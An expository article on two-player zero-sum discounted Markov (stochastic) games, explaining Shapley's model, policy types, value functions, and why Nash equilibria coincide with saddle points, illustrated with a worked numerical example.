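# Nash equilibrium and saddle points in two-player zero-sum discounted Markov games

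## What is a two-player zero-sum discounted Markov game?

A two-player zero-sum discounted Markov game is a mathematical model of a contest that runs over many steps. At each step, two players with opposite interests choose actions at the same time. Their actions together determine a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of the situations they could face next. Later payments count for less. Mathematicians mostly use the older name, stochastic game, while machine-learning researchers usually say Markov game.

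Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). According to Solan and Vieille's retrospective, *Stochastic games* (2015), it was the first general dynamic model of a game. Thuijsman explains in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games* (1992) that Shapley combined John von Neumann's matrix game, in which two opponents play once, with Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, in which a single decision-maker controls a changing system. Both are special cases of the model, and most of what follows relies on one or the other.

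### Matrix games and von Neumann's theorem

A matrix game is a table of numbers. One player, the maximizer, picks a row. The other, the minimizer, picks a column without seeing the row, and then pays the maximizer the number where the row and column cross. If the number is negative, the maximizer pays the minimizer instead. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

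In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin. The maximizer wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Minimizer: heads | Minimizer: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Maximizer: tails** | −1 | 1 |

A maximizer who always plays heads can be exploited by a minimizer who notices, so a fixed choice guarantees only −1. The maximizer can guarantee more by randomizing with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the rows (or, for the minimizer, over the columns). If the maximizer plays heads with probability x and the minimizer plays heads with probability y, the expected payoff is (2x−1)(2y−1). With x = 1/2, this is 0 for every y, and with y = 1/2, the minimizer likewise holds the maximizer to 0.

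Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite matrix game has a number like this 0. For any real matrix A there are mixed strategies x\* and y\* such that, for all mixed strategies x and y,

xᵀAy\* ≤ x\*ᵀAy\* ≤ x\*ᵀAy.

The expression xᵀAy is the expected payoff when the players mix according to x and y. The number in the middle is the value of the game, val(A). On the left, a minimizer who uses y\* never pays more than the value on average; on the right, a maximizer who uses x\* never receives less. The theorem also has an equivalent form,

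max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, stress that these guarantees hold even if each player knows the other's strategy. In matching pennies, for example, a player can announce that they will choose by tossing a fair coin and be no worse off, as long as the result of the toss stays secret.

### States, actions and one round of play

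A Markov game strings matrix games together. It has these ingredients:

- a finite set S of states;
- in each state s, a finite set A(s) of actions for the maximizer and a finite set B(s) for the minimizer;
- a payoff r(s,a,b), which the minimizer pays the maximizer when they choose a and b in state s;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,b), the chance that the next state is s′;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1.

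*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) describes a round as follows. Both players know the current state s. They simultaneously choose actions a and b, one player pays the other r(s,a,b), and both actions become public. The next state is then drawn from P(·|s,a,b), both players learn it, and the next round begins there.

The maximizer wants the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … to be as large as possible, where rₜ is the payoff in round t, and the minimizer wants it to be as small as possible. If no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the sum cannot exceed M/(1−γ) in absolute value, so it is always finite. These games are harder than a series of separate matrix games because, as Vrieze (1987) notes in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, a player has to weigh the current payoff against the prospects in the states that may follow.

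In general, both players choose their actions simultaneously. Winnicki and Srikant (2023) remark in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the model also includes games in which the players take turns. To model turn-taking, we give one of the players only a single action in each state.

The running example is a game with γ = 1/2 and one live state, in which each player has two actions.

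| | Minimizer: action 1 | Minimizer: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: action 1** | payoff 1, play stays in the state | payoff 0, the game ends |
| **Maximizer: action 2** | payoff 0, the game ends | payoff 1, the game ends |

"The game ends" means that play moves to a second state, which it never leaves and where every payoff is 0. Renault calls a state absorbing if play cannot leave it. The example is matching pennies with 0 in place of −1, except that a match on action 1 leads to another round. This makes action 1 more attractive to the maximizer than action 2, and more dangerous for the minimizer, by an amount that depends on how the players behave in later rounds.

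### Kinds of policy

A policy (called a "strategy" in older texts) is a full plan for playing the game. Policies differ in what the choice of action may depend on.

A history-dependent policy chooses a probability distribution over the available actions based on all states so far and all past actions of both players. Thuijsman notes that players observe each other's past actions but never the probabilities behind them. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the round number. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so a player who returns to a state uses the same action probabilities as before. Stationary policies are therefore a special case of Markov policies, which are a special case of history-dependent policies.

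A deterministic, or pure, policy chooses actions without randomizing, and it may be stationary or depend on the whole past. Only the stationary deterministic policies are finite in number. With ten states and three actions in each, a player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them.

In the running example, the first two kinds are the same. The game stays in the live state after a round only if both players chose action 1, so anyone still playing in round 5 knows the complete history. A player's choice in the live state can therefore depend only on the round number.

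A player can randomize afresh at every step, or randomly choose one deterministic plan at the start and follow it throughout. Sorin explains in *Classification and Basic Tools* why this choice makes no difference in general. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn, for every plan of one type there is a plan of the other that produces the same probabilities over the course of play, whatever the opponent does. The theorem requires players to remember what they did and knew, which the model assumes.

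The equivalent plan need not be stationary, though. Suppose the minimizer in the running example always plays action 1. A maximizer who always plays action 1 collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and one who always plays action 2 collects 0. Tossing a fair coin once, before the game, to choose between these plans gives an average of 1. Tossing the coin anew in every round gives an average w that satisfies w = ½(1 + w/2), so w = 2/3. To reproduce the single toss round by round, the maximizer has to play action 1 with probability 1/2 in the first round and with certainty in any later round, which is a Markov policy but not a stationary one.

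### The value of a pair of stationary policies

Let the maximizer use a stationary policy μ and the minimizer a stationary policy ν, where μ(a|s) and ν(b|s) are the probabilities of actions a and b in state s. Averaging over both players' randomness leaves a vector of expected immediate payoffs, with one entry per state, and a matrix of transition probabilities between states:

r(s) = Σₐ Σ_b μ(a|s) ν(b|s) r(s,a,b),

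P(s,s′) = Σₐ Σ_b μ(a|s) ν(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b).

Once both policies are in place nobody has any decision left to make, and the state wanders at random according to P. Row s of the matrix power Pᵗ holds the probabilities of being in each state after t rounds from a start in s. The expected payoff in round t is therefore Pᵗr, and the value function, the vector of expected discounted totals from each starting state, is

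V(μ,ν) = r + γPr + γ²P²r + γ³P³r + …

Every term after the first contains a factor γP. Taking it out leaves the original series in the brackets:

V(μ,ν) = r + γP(r + γPr + γ²P²r + …) = r + γPV(μ,ν).

In this equation, the value of a state is the immediate payoff plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Vrieze and Thuijsman both base their treatment of the discounted game on it.

It is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. With I for the identity matrix, it becomes (I − γP)V = r, and the solution is

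V(μ,ν) = (I − γP)⁻¹r.

The matrix I − γP is always invertible. If (I − γP)z = 0 for some vector z, then z = γPz. Each row of P averages the entries of z, so the largest entry of γPz in absolute value is at most γ times that of z. Since γ is below 1, z must be zero. The same shrinking lets us compute V without inverting the matrix, by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing the current estimate V with r + γPV. Winnicki and Srikant use the fact that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

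For the running example, let p be the probability that the maximizer plays action 1, and q the probability that the minimizer does. A stationary policy is then a single number, because only the live state offers a choice. The players match on action 1 with probability pq and on action 2 with probability (1−p)(1−q), and either match pays 1. The expected immediate payoff is

pq + (1−p)(1−q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq.

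Play continues with probability pq. If the live state comes first and the ended state second, then r = (1−p−q+2pq, 0), and P has the rows (pq, 1−pq) and (0, 1). The second equation of the system makes the ended state worth 0. The first is

V(p,q) = (1 − p − q + 2pq) + ½·pq·V(p,q),

and solving it for V(p,q) gives

**V(p,q) = (1 − p − q + 2pq) / (1 − pq/2).**

If both players always choose action 1, the result is V(1,1) = 2, the most the game can yield. If both always choose action 2, it is V(0,0) = 1, and if one always chooses action 1 and the other always chooses action 2, it is 0. If each player tosses a fair coin to choose every action, the result is V(½,½) = (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7, or about 0.571. Starting from 0, the repeated-guess method approaches this value quickly, producing 0.5, then 0.5625, then about 0.5703.

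### Playing against a fixed stationary policy

Now suppose only the minimizer has settled on a stationary policy ν, and the maximizer knows it. The minimizer has become part of the surroundings. Averaging over ν's randomness gives payoffs and transition probabilities that depend on the maximizer's action alone:

r^ν(s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) r(s,a,b),

P^ν(s′|s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b).

When one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a Markov decision process, the one-player version of a Markov game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step in the same way, with the fixed policy as part of the environment.

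Vrieze shows that the maximizer gains nothing here by remembering the past, so the reduction is safe. For any history-dependent policy of the maximizer and any starting state, we can build a new policy that depends only on the round and the current state. In state s at round t, the new policy chooses each action with the same probability as the old policy does, given that play is in s at round t. Because the minimizer's choice depends only on the current state, an induction over the rounds shows that both policies lead to each state, and to each pair of actions in it, with the same probability in every round. The expected payoffs are therefore equal in every round.

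So the maximizer only has to solve the decision process, and its best attainable values W satisfy

W(s) = max over a of [ r^ν(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P^ν(s′|s,a) W(s′) ].

A finite list has a largest entry, and no average over the list can exceed it. In each state, choosing an action that attains the largest entry gives a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from all starting states, a result Thuijsman credits to David Blackwell's 1962 work. Renault explains that no randomness is needed because, without an opponent, each state's matrix has a single column, and the value of such a matrix game is its largest entry. The same argument applies with the roles reversed. Against a fixed stationary μ, the minimizer faces a decision process in which the aim is to minimize the total, and some stationary deterministic policy is again optimal.

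The running example shows this. Against q = 1/2, either action has an even chance of a match, so the expected immediate payoff is 1/2 whatever the maximizer does, and the two actions differ only in their future payoffs. Always playing action 1 is worth V(1,½) = 2/3, always playing action 2 is worth V(0,½) = 1/2, and the mixture p = 1/2 is worth 4/7. Against q = 1/4, action 2 is better, with a value of 3/4 compared to 2/7 for action 1.

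A player may have more than one best response. In matching pennies, for example, every strategy earns 0 on average against an opponent who chooses by flipping a fair coin. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) removes such ties by including an entropy term in the objective, which rewards randomness, so that each player has exactly one best policy against any fixed policy of the other.

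A deterministic policy can still be exploited. If the maximizer responds to q = 1/2 by always choosing action 1, it gets 2/3 only as long as the minimizer keeps playing q = 1/2. A minimizer who notices will switch to action 2, which reduces the payoff to 0. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) notes that a Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the optimal policy in a Markov game may have to randomize.

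### Discounting as random stopping

In financial terms, if the interest rate is i per step, a payment of 1 at the next step is worth 1/(1+i) today, so the discount factor is γ = 1/(1+i). The running example's γ = 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per step, which is high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

Discounting can also be read as a chance that the game ends, which is closer to the model's origin. In this reading, every payment counts in full, but after each round the game stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the players have done. Round t then takes place with probability γᵗ, so it contributes γᵗ times the expected payoff in that round to the expected total. Summed over all rounds, these contributions equal the expected discounted total. Every pair of policies therefore has the same value in both games, and the players have the same preferences among policies. The stopping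 game lasts 1/(1−γ) rounds on average, which is 2 for γ = 1/2 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The discounted and stopping versions are equivalent only in their expected totals. If both players in the running example always choose action 1, the discounted total is certain to be 2. In the stopping version, the total is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, which averages 2. A risk-averse player would care about this difference, but the model assumes that players care only about the expected total.

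*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) adds a third reading, in which each round has a weight and the weights sum to 1. Round t, counting from 0, has weight (1−γ)γᵗ, so the first n rounds have total weight 1−γⁿ. With γ = 1/2, the first three rounds have seven eighths of the weight. Thuijsman, Renault and Sorin all multiply their totals by 1−γ in this way, which keeps them in the same range as the single payoffs. On that scale the 4/7 above becomes 2/7. Renault uses the term "discount factor" for λ = 1−γ, so a discount factor close to 0 in that notation means the players are patient, whereas γ close to 0 means they are impatient.

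Shapley stated his 1953 model in the stopping form. In Kalogiannis's restatement (*Shapley's Stochastic Games*, 2021), every pair of actions in every state has a positive probability of ending the game, and the players add up their payoffs without discounting. Let σ be the smallest of these stopping probabilities and M the largest payoff in absolute value. Play reaches round t with probability at most (1−σ)ᵗ, so the expected total is at most M + (1−σ)M + (1−σ)²M + … = M/σ. With σ = 1−γ, this is the earlier bound M/(1−γ). Shapley proved that both players have optimal stationary policies in such games, where play is certain to stop. Stephen Patek later studied games without this guarantee, in which some policies let play go on forever.

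Shapley's version is slightly more general than discounting by a constant, because the chance of stopping may depend on the state and the actions. Vrieze describes how to translate stopping into discounting by treating the probability of continuing after (s,a,b) as a discount factor specific to that state and pair of actions, and rescaling the transition probabilities so that they again sum to 1. The discounted game is then the special case in which all these factors are equal. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) shows that a value and an equilibrium exist for games in which the discount depends on the state and both players may also choose to stop.

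The running example fits Shapley's form when a coin toss replaces the discount. A match on action 1 then ends the game with probability 1/2, and every other outcome ends it for certain. So σ = 1/2, M = 1, and V(1,1) attains the bound M/σ = 2. After each round, play continues with probability pq/2, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − pq/2), and V(p,q) is that number times the expected payoff per round.

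## Why is a Nash equilibrium of such a game the same as a saddle point?

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. At a saddle point, the value function is as high as the maximizer can make it against the minimizer's policy, and as low as the minimizer can make it against the maximizer's. The two conditions are the same in a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss.

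### From Nash's condition to two inequalities

John Nash introduced the equilibrium concept for games with any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he stated the condition that each player's strategy maximizes that player's payoff while the other players' strategies stay fixed.

In a zero-sum Markov game, the maximizer's payoff is V(μ,ν) and the minimizer's is −V(μ,ν). So a pair (μ\*,ν\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, at every state,

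V(μ\*,ν\*) ≥ V(μ,ν\*) for every policy μ,

−V(μ\*,ν\*) ≥ −V(μ\*,ν) for every policy ν.

Multiplying the second line by −1 reverses its inequality sign:

V(μ\*,ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*,ν) for every policy ν.

Both conditions now concern the same function, so we can join them:

**V(μ,ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*,ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*,ν) for all policies μ and ν.**

These are the saddle-point inequalities. Since V has one entry per state, they must hold entry by entry. Each step of the derivation is reversible, so every saddle point is also a Nash equilibrium. Winnicki and Srikant define a Nash equilibrium directly by the two inequalities. Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, derives them from Nash's condition, but player 1 minimizes a cost there, so the two outer terms change places.

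The left inequality means that the maximizer cannot gain by deviating from μ\* when the minimizer plays ν\*. It also means that by playing ν\*, the minimizer keeps the expected total payment from exceeding V(μ\*,ν\*), whatever the maximizer does. Similarly, the right inequality means that the minimizer cannot gain by deviating from ν\* when the maximizer plays μ\*, and that playing μ\* guarantees the maximizer an expected total payment of at least V(μ\*,ν\*). In a general game, a Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations but does not guarantee either player their equilibrium payoff, because an opponent's deviation that lowers their own payoff may also lower the other player's.

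The running example has an equilibrium at p = q ≈ 0.43845, with a value of about 0.5616 in the live state. To check the left inequality, we put q = 0.43845 into the formula for V(p,q):

V(p, 0.43845) ≈ (0.56155 − 0.12310p) / (1 − 0.21922p).

The numerator is 0.56155 times the denominator, up to rounding, so the result is about 0.5616 for every p. The formula is symmetric in p and q, so V(0.43845, q) is also about 0.5616 for every q. Both inequalities therefore hold as equalities for stationary deviations. As in matching pennies, a player facing the equilibrium policy does equally well with either action.

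The pair p = q = 1/2 fails both inequalities. Its value is 4/7, or about 0.571, but the maximizer can raise this to 2/3 by always playing action 1, and the minimizer can lower it to 1/2 by always playing action 2. The maximizer cannot guarantee 4/7, which is more than the equilibrium value.

A strategy pair can also have the equilibrium value without being an equilibrium. If the maximizer keeps p = 0.43845 and the minimizer always plays action 2, the payoff is still 0.5616, but the maximizer could then get 1 by always playing action 2 too. Nash called a game "strongly solvable" if a player who leaves an equilibrium without lowering their own payoff always reaches another equilibrium. Zero-sum games generally lack this property and can have it only if they have a saddle point in pure strategies.

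The same holds for games in which the players' payoffs sum to a constant K in every round, which Krishnamurthy notes are equivalent to zero-sum games. If we subtract K/2 from each player's payoff in every round, the payoffs sum to zero. This lowers each player's discounted total by K/(2(1−γ)) whatever the policies are, so neither player's preferences change.

### What each player can guarantee alone

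A policy μ for the maximizer guarantees a payoff of at least min over ν of V(μ,ν), and the largest such guarantee is the max-min value. A policy ν for the minimizer keeps the payoff to at most max over μ of V(μ,ν), and the smallest such bound is the min-max value. A player attains their value if they have a policy that achieves it exactly at every state.

A saddle point exists exactly when the max-min and min-max values are equal and both players can attain them. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) proves this for games played once, and the same argument works for Markov games if we require each inequality to hold in every state.

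We first need the fact that the max-min value never exceeds the min-max value. For any μ and ν,

min over ν′ of V(μ,ν′) ≤ V(μ,ν) ≤ max over μ′ of V(μ′,ν).

The left end depends only on μ and the right end only on ν, so every guarantee is at most every ceiling. In particular, the largest guarantee is at most the lowest ceiling.

Now let (μ\*,ν\*) be a saddle point. Then

min-max value ≤ max over μ of V(μ,ν\*) = V(μ\*,ν\*) = min over ν of V(μ\*,ν) ≤ max-min value.

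The two equalities restate the saddle-point inequalities. The outer steps hold because ν\* is one of the policies the minimizer could choose, and μ\* is one of the policies the maximizer could choose. Since the max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value, all the quantities in the line are equal. So μ\* attains the max-min value and ν\* attains the min-max value.

For the converse, let the two values both equal v, and let μ° and ν° attain them. Then V(μ°,ν) ≥ v for every ν, and V(μ,ν°) ≤ v for every μ. Setting ν = ν° in one inequality and μ = μ° in the other gives V(μ°,ν°) = v. Hence

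V(μ,ν°) ≤ V(μ°,ν°) ≤ V(μ°,ν),

and (μ°,ν°) is a saddle point.

A saddle point requires the max-min and min-max values to be equal and each player to have a policy that attains that value. Vrieze cites the "big match", a game of David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson in which the players care about the average payoff per round. Its max-min and min-max values are equal, but one player has no optimal policy, so there is no saddle point. Shapley proved that both players have optimal stationary policies in finite discounted games, so these games always have a saddle point.

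The equivalence means the players can find an equilibrium without coordinating. Each can look for a policy with the best worst case, and any two such policies form an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein describe this as a link between individual decision-making and equilibrium. Worst-case reasoning is reasonable in a zero-sum game because an opponent who plays well is trying to bring about the worst case.

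It also follows that a player cannot benefit from losing an action. If we take an action away from the maximizer, the max-min value becomes a maximum over fewer policies, so it cannot rise. In the running example, a maximizer who has only one action left gets 0, because the minimizer always plays the other action.

### One value and interchangeable policies

A game may have many equilibria. Suppose we give the maximizer in the running example a third action identical to action 1. The maximizer can then divide the probability 0.438 between these two actions in any proportion, which gives infinitely many equilibria. They all have the same value, as do all equilibria of any given two-player zero-sum discounted Markov game.

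To prove it, let (μ₁,ν₁) and (μ₂,ν₂) be equilibria. The minimizer cannot gain by leaving the first pair for ν₂, and the maximizer cannot gain by leaving the second pair for μ₁. Therefore

V(μ₁,ν₁) ≤ V(μ₁,ν₂) ≤ V(μ₂,ν₂).

Exchanging the two equilibria in this argument gives

V(μ₂,ν₂) ≤ V(μ₂,ν₁) ≤ V(μ₁,ν₁).

So all four combinations have the same value at every state, and we can speak of the value of the game, V\*, without saying which equilibrium we mean.

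The players can also exchange policies between equilibria. Take the mixed pair (μ₁,ν₂). For every μ and every ν,

V(μ,ν₂) ≤ V(μ₂,ν₂) = V(μ₁,ν₂) = V(μ₁,ν₁) ≤ V(μ₁,ν).

This is the saddle-point condition for (μ₁,ν₂), and the same argument works for (μ₂,ν₁). A maximizer with an equilibrium policy therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium the minimizer is playing. Nash described the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game as all pairs of opposing "good strategies".

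These proofs do not require stationary policies. Even if the players use policies that depend on the whole past, with threats and rewards for earlier behaviour, every equilibrium has the same value.

In *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021) use a related inequality to show that the value is unique in games with a fixed number of rounds. For any policies μ and ν, the value is at least the payoff that μ guarantees and at most the payoff that ν allows. In the running example, p = 1/2 guarantees at least 1/2 and q = 1/2 allows at most 2/3, so V\* lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

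### Where the players' interests are not opposed

Both properties can fail when the game is not zero-sum. Nash gave the following example, in which each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2: α | Player 2: β |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Player 1: b** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

The players have identical interests and only need to coordinate. The pairs (a,α) and (b,β) are both equilibria, and each gives both players a payoff of 1. In a third equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin, and each expects (1−10)/2 = −4.5. So the equilibria do not all have the same value. The policies are not interchangeable either. If player 1 plays a, expecting (a,α), and player 2 plays β, expecting (b,β), both lose 10.

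The proof for zero-sum games fails at its first inequality in this example. In a zero-sum game, if player 2 has no reason to switch from α to β, the switch cannot hurt player 1. Here the switch would lower both players' payoffs by eleven points, so player 2 has no reason to make it, even though it would hurt player 1.

In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they choose (a,α) and 0 otherwise. The pair (b,β) is an equilibrium because neither player can improve on 0 alone, though Nash called it unstable. If player 1 cannot play b, player 2's best reply is α and both players get 1. Losing an option can therefore make player 1 better off, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

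These one-round games are also Markov games that end after the first round. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that every finite Markov game with any number of players has an equilibrium, as Arlington Fink proved in 1964, but that general-sum games typically have several, with different payoffs.

### Which deviations do we have to check?

The saddle-point inequalities cover every possible policy, including those that use the whole history of play, so we cannot test all the policies one by one. But when μ\* and ν\* are stationary, it is enough to test stationary deterministic deviations, and there are only finitely many of these.

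This follows from Vrieze's result that, against a fixed stationary ν\*, some stationary deterministic policy does as well for the maximizer as any policy that uses the past. So if no stationary deterministic policy improves on V(μ\*,ν\*), no other policy does. The same holds for the minimizer.

So if a pair of stationary policies is an equilibrium among stationary policies, it is also an equilibrium among all policies. Krishnamurthy's definition allows only stationary deviations, but for stationary pairs it is equivalent to the definition that allows all deviations.

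The list of deterministic policies can still be long, but we can shorten the work by testing one action at a time. Let v = V(μ\*,ν\*). The maximizer has no profitable deviation exactly when

r^ν\*(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P^ν\*(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≤ v(s) for every state s and action a.

The left side is the payoff from playing a once and then returning to μ\*. If it exceeds v(s) for some state s and action a, the maximizer can gain by deviating this way, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

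Now suppose that the inequality always holds, and let μ be any stationary policy. Averaging over the actions that μ chooses gives r + γPv ≤ v, where r and P belong to the pair (μ,ν\*). The entries of P are never negative, so we can substitute r + γPv for v on the left without breaking the inequality:

r + γP(r + γPv) ≤ r + γPv ≤ v.

If we continue in this way, the left side converges to V(μ,ν\*), which is therefore at most v. Vrieze uses this comparison to prove that optimal stationary policies exist. The inequalities are reversed for the minimizer. With ten states and three actions per state, the test requires checking 30 inequalities per player instead of 59,049 policies.

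In the live state of the running example, the test takes two inequalities per player. If the minimizer uses q = 0.43845, the maximizer's action 1 is worth 0.43845 × (1 + 0.5616/2) ≈ 0.5616, and action 2 is worth 1 − 0.43845 ≈ 0.5616, so neither exceeds the value. By symmetry, each of the minimizer's actions also gives a payoff of 0.5616. These four payoffs show that neither player can gain by deviating, even with a strategy that depends on the past.

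The fixed policy must be stationary to guarantee a stationary best response. Suppose the minimizer plays action 1 in the first round and action 2 from then on. The maximizer can collect 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 by playing the same actions. A stationary policy that plays action 1 with probability p gets only p + p(1−p)/2, which is at most 1. So the best response has to depend on the round, though it needs no randomness. Vrieze credits Monash with a 1979 proof that non-randomized policies suffice even against opponents who use the whole history.

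### Equilibrium at every state or from one starting distribution

The definition above requires the inequalities to hold from every starting state. Some authors ask for less. They fix a starting distribution ρ, which gives the probability that play begins in each state, and compare only the averages

V_ρ(μ,ν) = Σ_s ρ(s) V(μ,ν)(s).

A pair (μ\*,ν\*) is then an equilibrium for ρ if V_ρ(μ,ν\*) ≤ V_ρ(μ\*,ν\*) ≤ V_ρ(μ\*,ν) for all μ and ν. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* uses the term "Markov perfect equilibrium" for the stationary solution concept that Shapley and Fink studied. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* defines it by requiring the equilibrium condition to hold at every state.

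An equilibrium at every state is also an equilibrium for any ρ, because averaging the inequalities over states with weights ρ preserves them. An equilibrium for one particular ρ may not be an equilibrium at every state, as *Markov perfect equilibria in non-stationary mean-field games* (2019) notes for a related class of games.

To see how, we add an entrance state to the running example. There, the maximizer either takes 1 and ends the game, or takes 0 and moves to the live state, while the minimizer has no choice. Suppose play always begins at the entrance, and the players have these policies:

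- The maximizer ends the game at the entrance but would always play action 1 in the live state.
- The minimizer would always play action 2 in the live state.

The maximizer gets 1. If it instead entered the live state and switched to action 2 there, it would get 1 a round later, which is worth only 1/2 at the entrance. The minimizer cannot change the payoff, because play never reaches the live state. So the pair is an equilibrium for this starting distribution. It is not an equilibrium in the live state, where the policies give the maximizer 0 and switching to action 2 would give it 1. The live state's equilibrium value is about 0.5616, not 0.

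The two definitions agree for stationary pairs if ρ gives every state positive probability. Let (μ\*,ν\*) be an equilibrium for such a ρ. Against ν\*, the maximizer has a stationary policy μ̂ that is optimal from every starting state, so V(μ̂,ν\*) ≥ V(μ\*,ν\*) at every state. If the inequality were strict at any state, V_ρ(μ̂,ν\*) would exceed V_ρ(μ\*,ν\*) because ρ gives that state positive probability, which would contradict the equilibrium for ρ. So the two values are equal at every state, and μ\* is a best response to ν\* from every state. The same argument applies to the minimizer.

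In the example, even a 1 per cent chance of starting in the live state eliminates the false equilibrium. The original policies are then worth 0.99 on average, and the maximizer can raise this to 1 by switching to action 2 in the live state.

Positive starting weight is sufficient but not necessary. If play under (μ\*,ν\*) reaches a state with positive probability, a player who could do better there can gain by switching strategies once play arrives. Only states that the players never reach can fail the condition.

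*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) argues for the stronger definition because a disturbance can push a system into a state that was very unlikely under its starting distribution. Its examples are a sudden traffic jam in a network and a robot that drifts off its planned path, among others. A stationary equilibrium at every state remains an equilibrium after such a disturbance, because the players' expected future payoffs depend only on the current state.

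## Why can the order of max and min not simply be swapped?

A saddle point requires max_μ min_ν V(μ,ν) = min_ν max_μ V(μ,ν). The order of max and min determines which player chooses first, and choosing second is an advantage. Whether that advantage disappears depends on which policies the players may use and on the shape of V.

### The advantage of choosing second

We read these expressions from the outside in. In the max-min value, the maximizer commits to a policy, and the minimizer sees it before choosing. In the min-max value, the minimizer commits first. The second player sees the first player's policy but not the actions that will be randomly drawn from it.

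The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, because the maximizer cannot guarantee more than an upper bound that the minimizer can enforce. This holds for any function V and any policy sets. The difference between the two values is what a player gains by seeing the opponent's policy before choosing.

This gain can be large. Suppose each player in the running example may use only their two deterministic stationary policies. The payoffs from the live state are then as follows.

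| | Minimizer: always action 1 | Minimizer: always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: always action 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Maximizer: always action 2** | 0 | 1 |

If the maximizer commits to an action first, the minimizer picks the other action and the payoff is 0, so the max-min value is 0. If the minimizer commits first, the maximizer copies the choice and gets 2 or 1. The minimizer therefore chooses the action that gives 1, so the min-max value is 1. The equilibrium value of 0.5616 lies between these two values, and neither player can secure it without randomizing.

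### What the minimax theorems require

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the max-min and min-max values are equal. In von Neumann's theorem, the players choose probability distributions x and y, and the payoff xᵀAy is bilinear, meaning linear in each distribution when the other is fixed.

Later versions of the minimax theorem allow curved payoffs. They require each player to choose from a set that is convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points) and compact (it is bounded and includes its boundary). The payoff must be continuous, concave in the maximizer's choice and convex in the minimizer's. A function is concave if its value at any mixture of two points is at least the same mixture of its values at those points, and convex if it is at most that mixture.

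Without the condition on the payoff's shape, swapping max and min can change the value. Suppose the maximizer picks x and the minimizer picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the minimizer pays the maximizer (x−y)². If the maximizer picks first, the minimizer picks the same number and pays 0. If the minimizer picks first, the best choice is y = 1/2, and the maximizer gets 1/4 by picking 0 or 1. The payoff is convex in x instead of concave, so the maximizer cannot guard against both low and high y by picking a number in the middle. Tossing a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1 would earn the maximizer at least 1/4 on average against every y.

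In 1958 Maurice Sion weakened the condition, requiring the payoff only to be quasi-concave in the maximizer's choice and quasi-convex in the minimizer's. A function is quasi-concave if its value at any point between two others is at least the smaller of its values at those two points. Equivalently, for every number c, the choices that earn at least c form a convex set. A function is quasi-convex if its value at any point between two others is at most the larger of its values at those two points.

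The minimax theorem does not apply to stationary policies because V is neither concave in the maximizer's policy nor convex in the minimizer's. The theorem's other conditions hold. A stationary policy is a list of probability distributions, one per state, and the set of such lists is convex and compact. V is also continuous in the policies.

### Concavity fails with a single live state

Suppose the minimizer in the running example always plays action 1, so q = 1. The value formula becomes

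V(p,1) = p / (1 − p/2) = p + p²/2 + p³/4 + …

V is 0, 2/3 and 2 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. If V were concave in p, its value at 1/2 would be at least 1, the average of its values at 0 and 1. Concavity fails because a stationary policy uses the same probability p in every round. The maximizer must choose action 1 three times in a row to collect the third payment, for example, so halving p halves the first term of the series, quarters the second and divides the third by eight.

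The payoff is also not convex in the minimizer's strategy q. With p = 1/4, the payoffs at q = 0, 1/2 and 1 are 3/4, 8/15 and 2/7. The payoff at q = 1/2 is about 0.533, which is more than the average of the other two, about 0.518.

Quasi-concavity survives in this example. The denominator of V(p,q) is always positive, so V(p,q) ≥ c exactly when

(1 − p − q + 2pq) − c(1 − pq/2) ≥ 0.

For a fixed q, the left side is linear in p, so the values of p that satisfy the inequality form an interval. The same argument shows that V is quasi-convex in q. Sion's theorem therefore applies, and the two values are equal for stationary policies.

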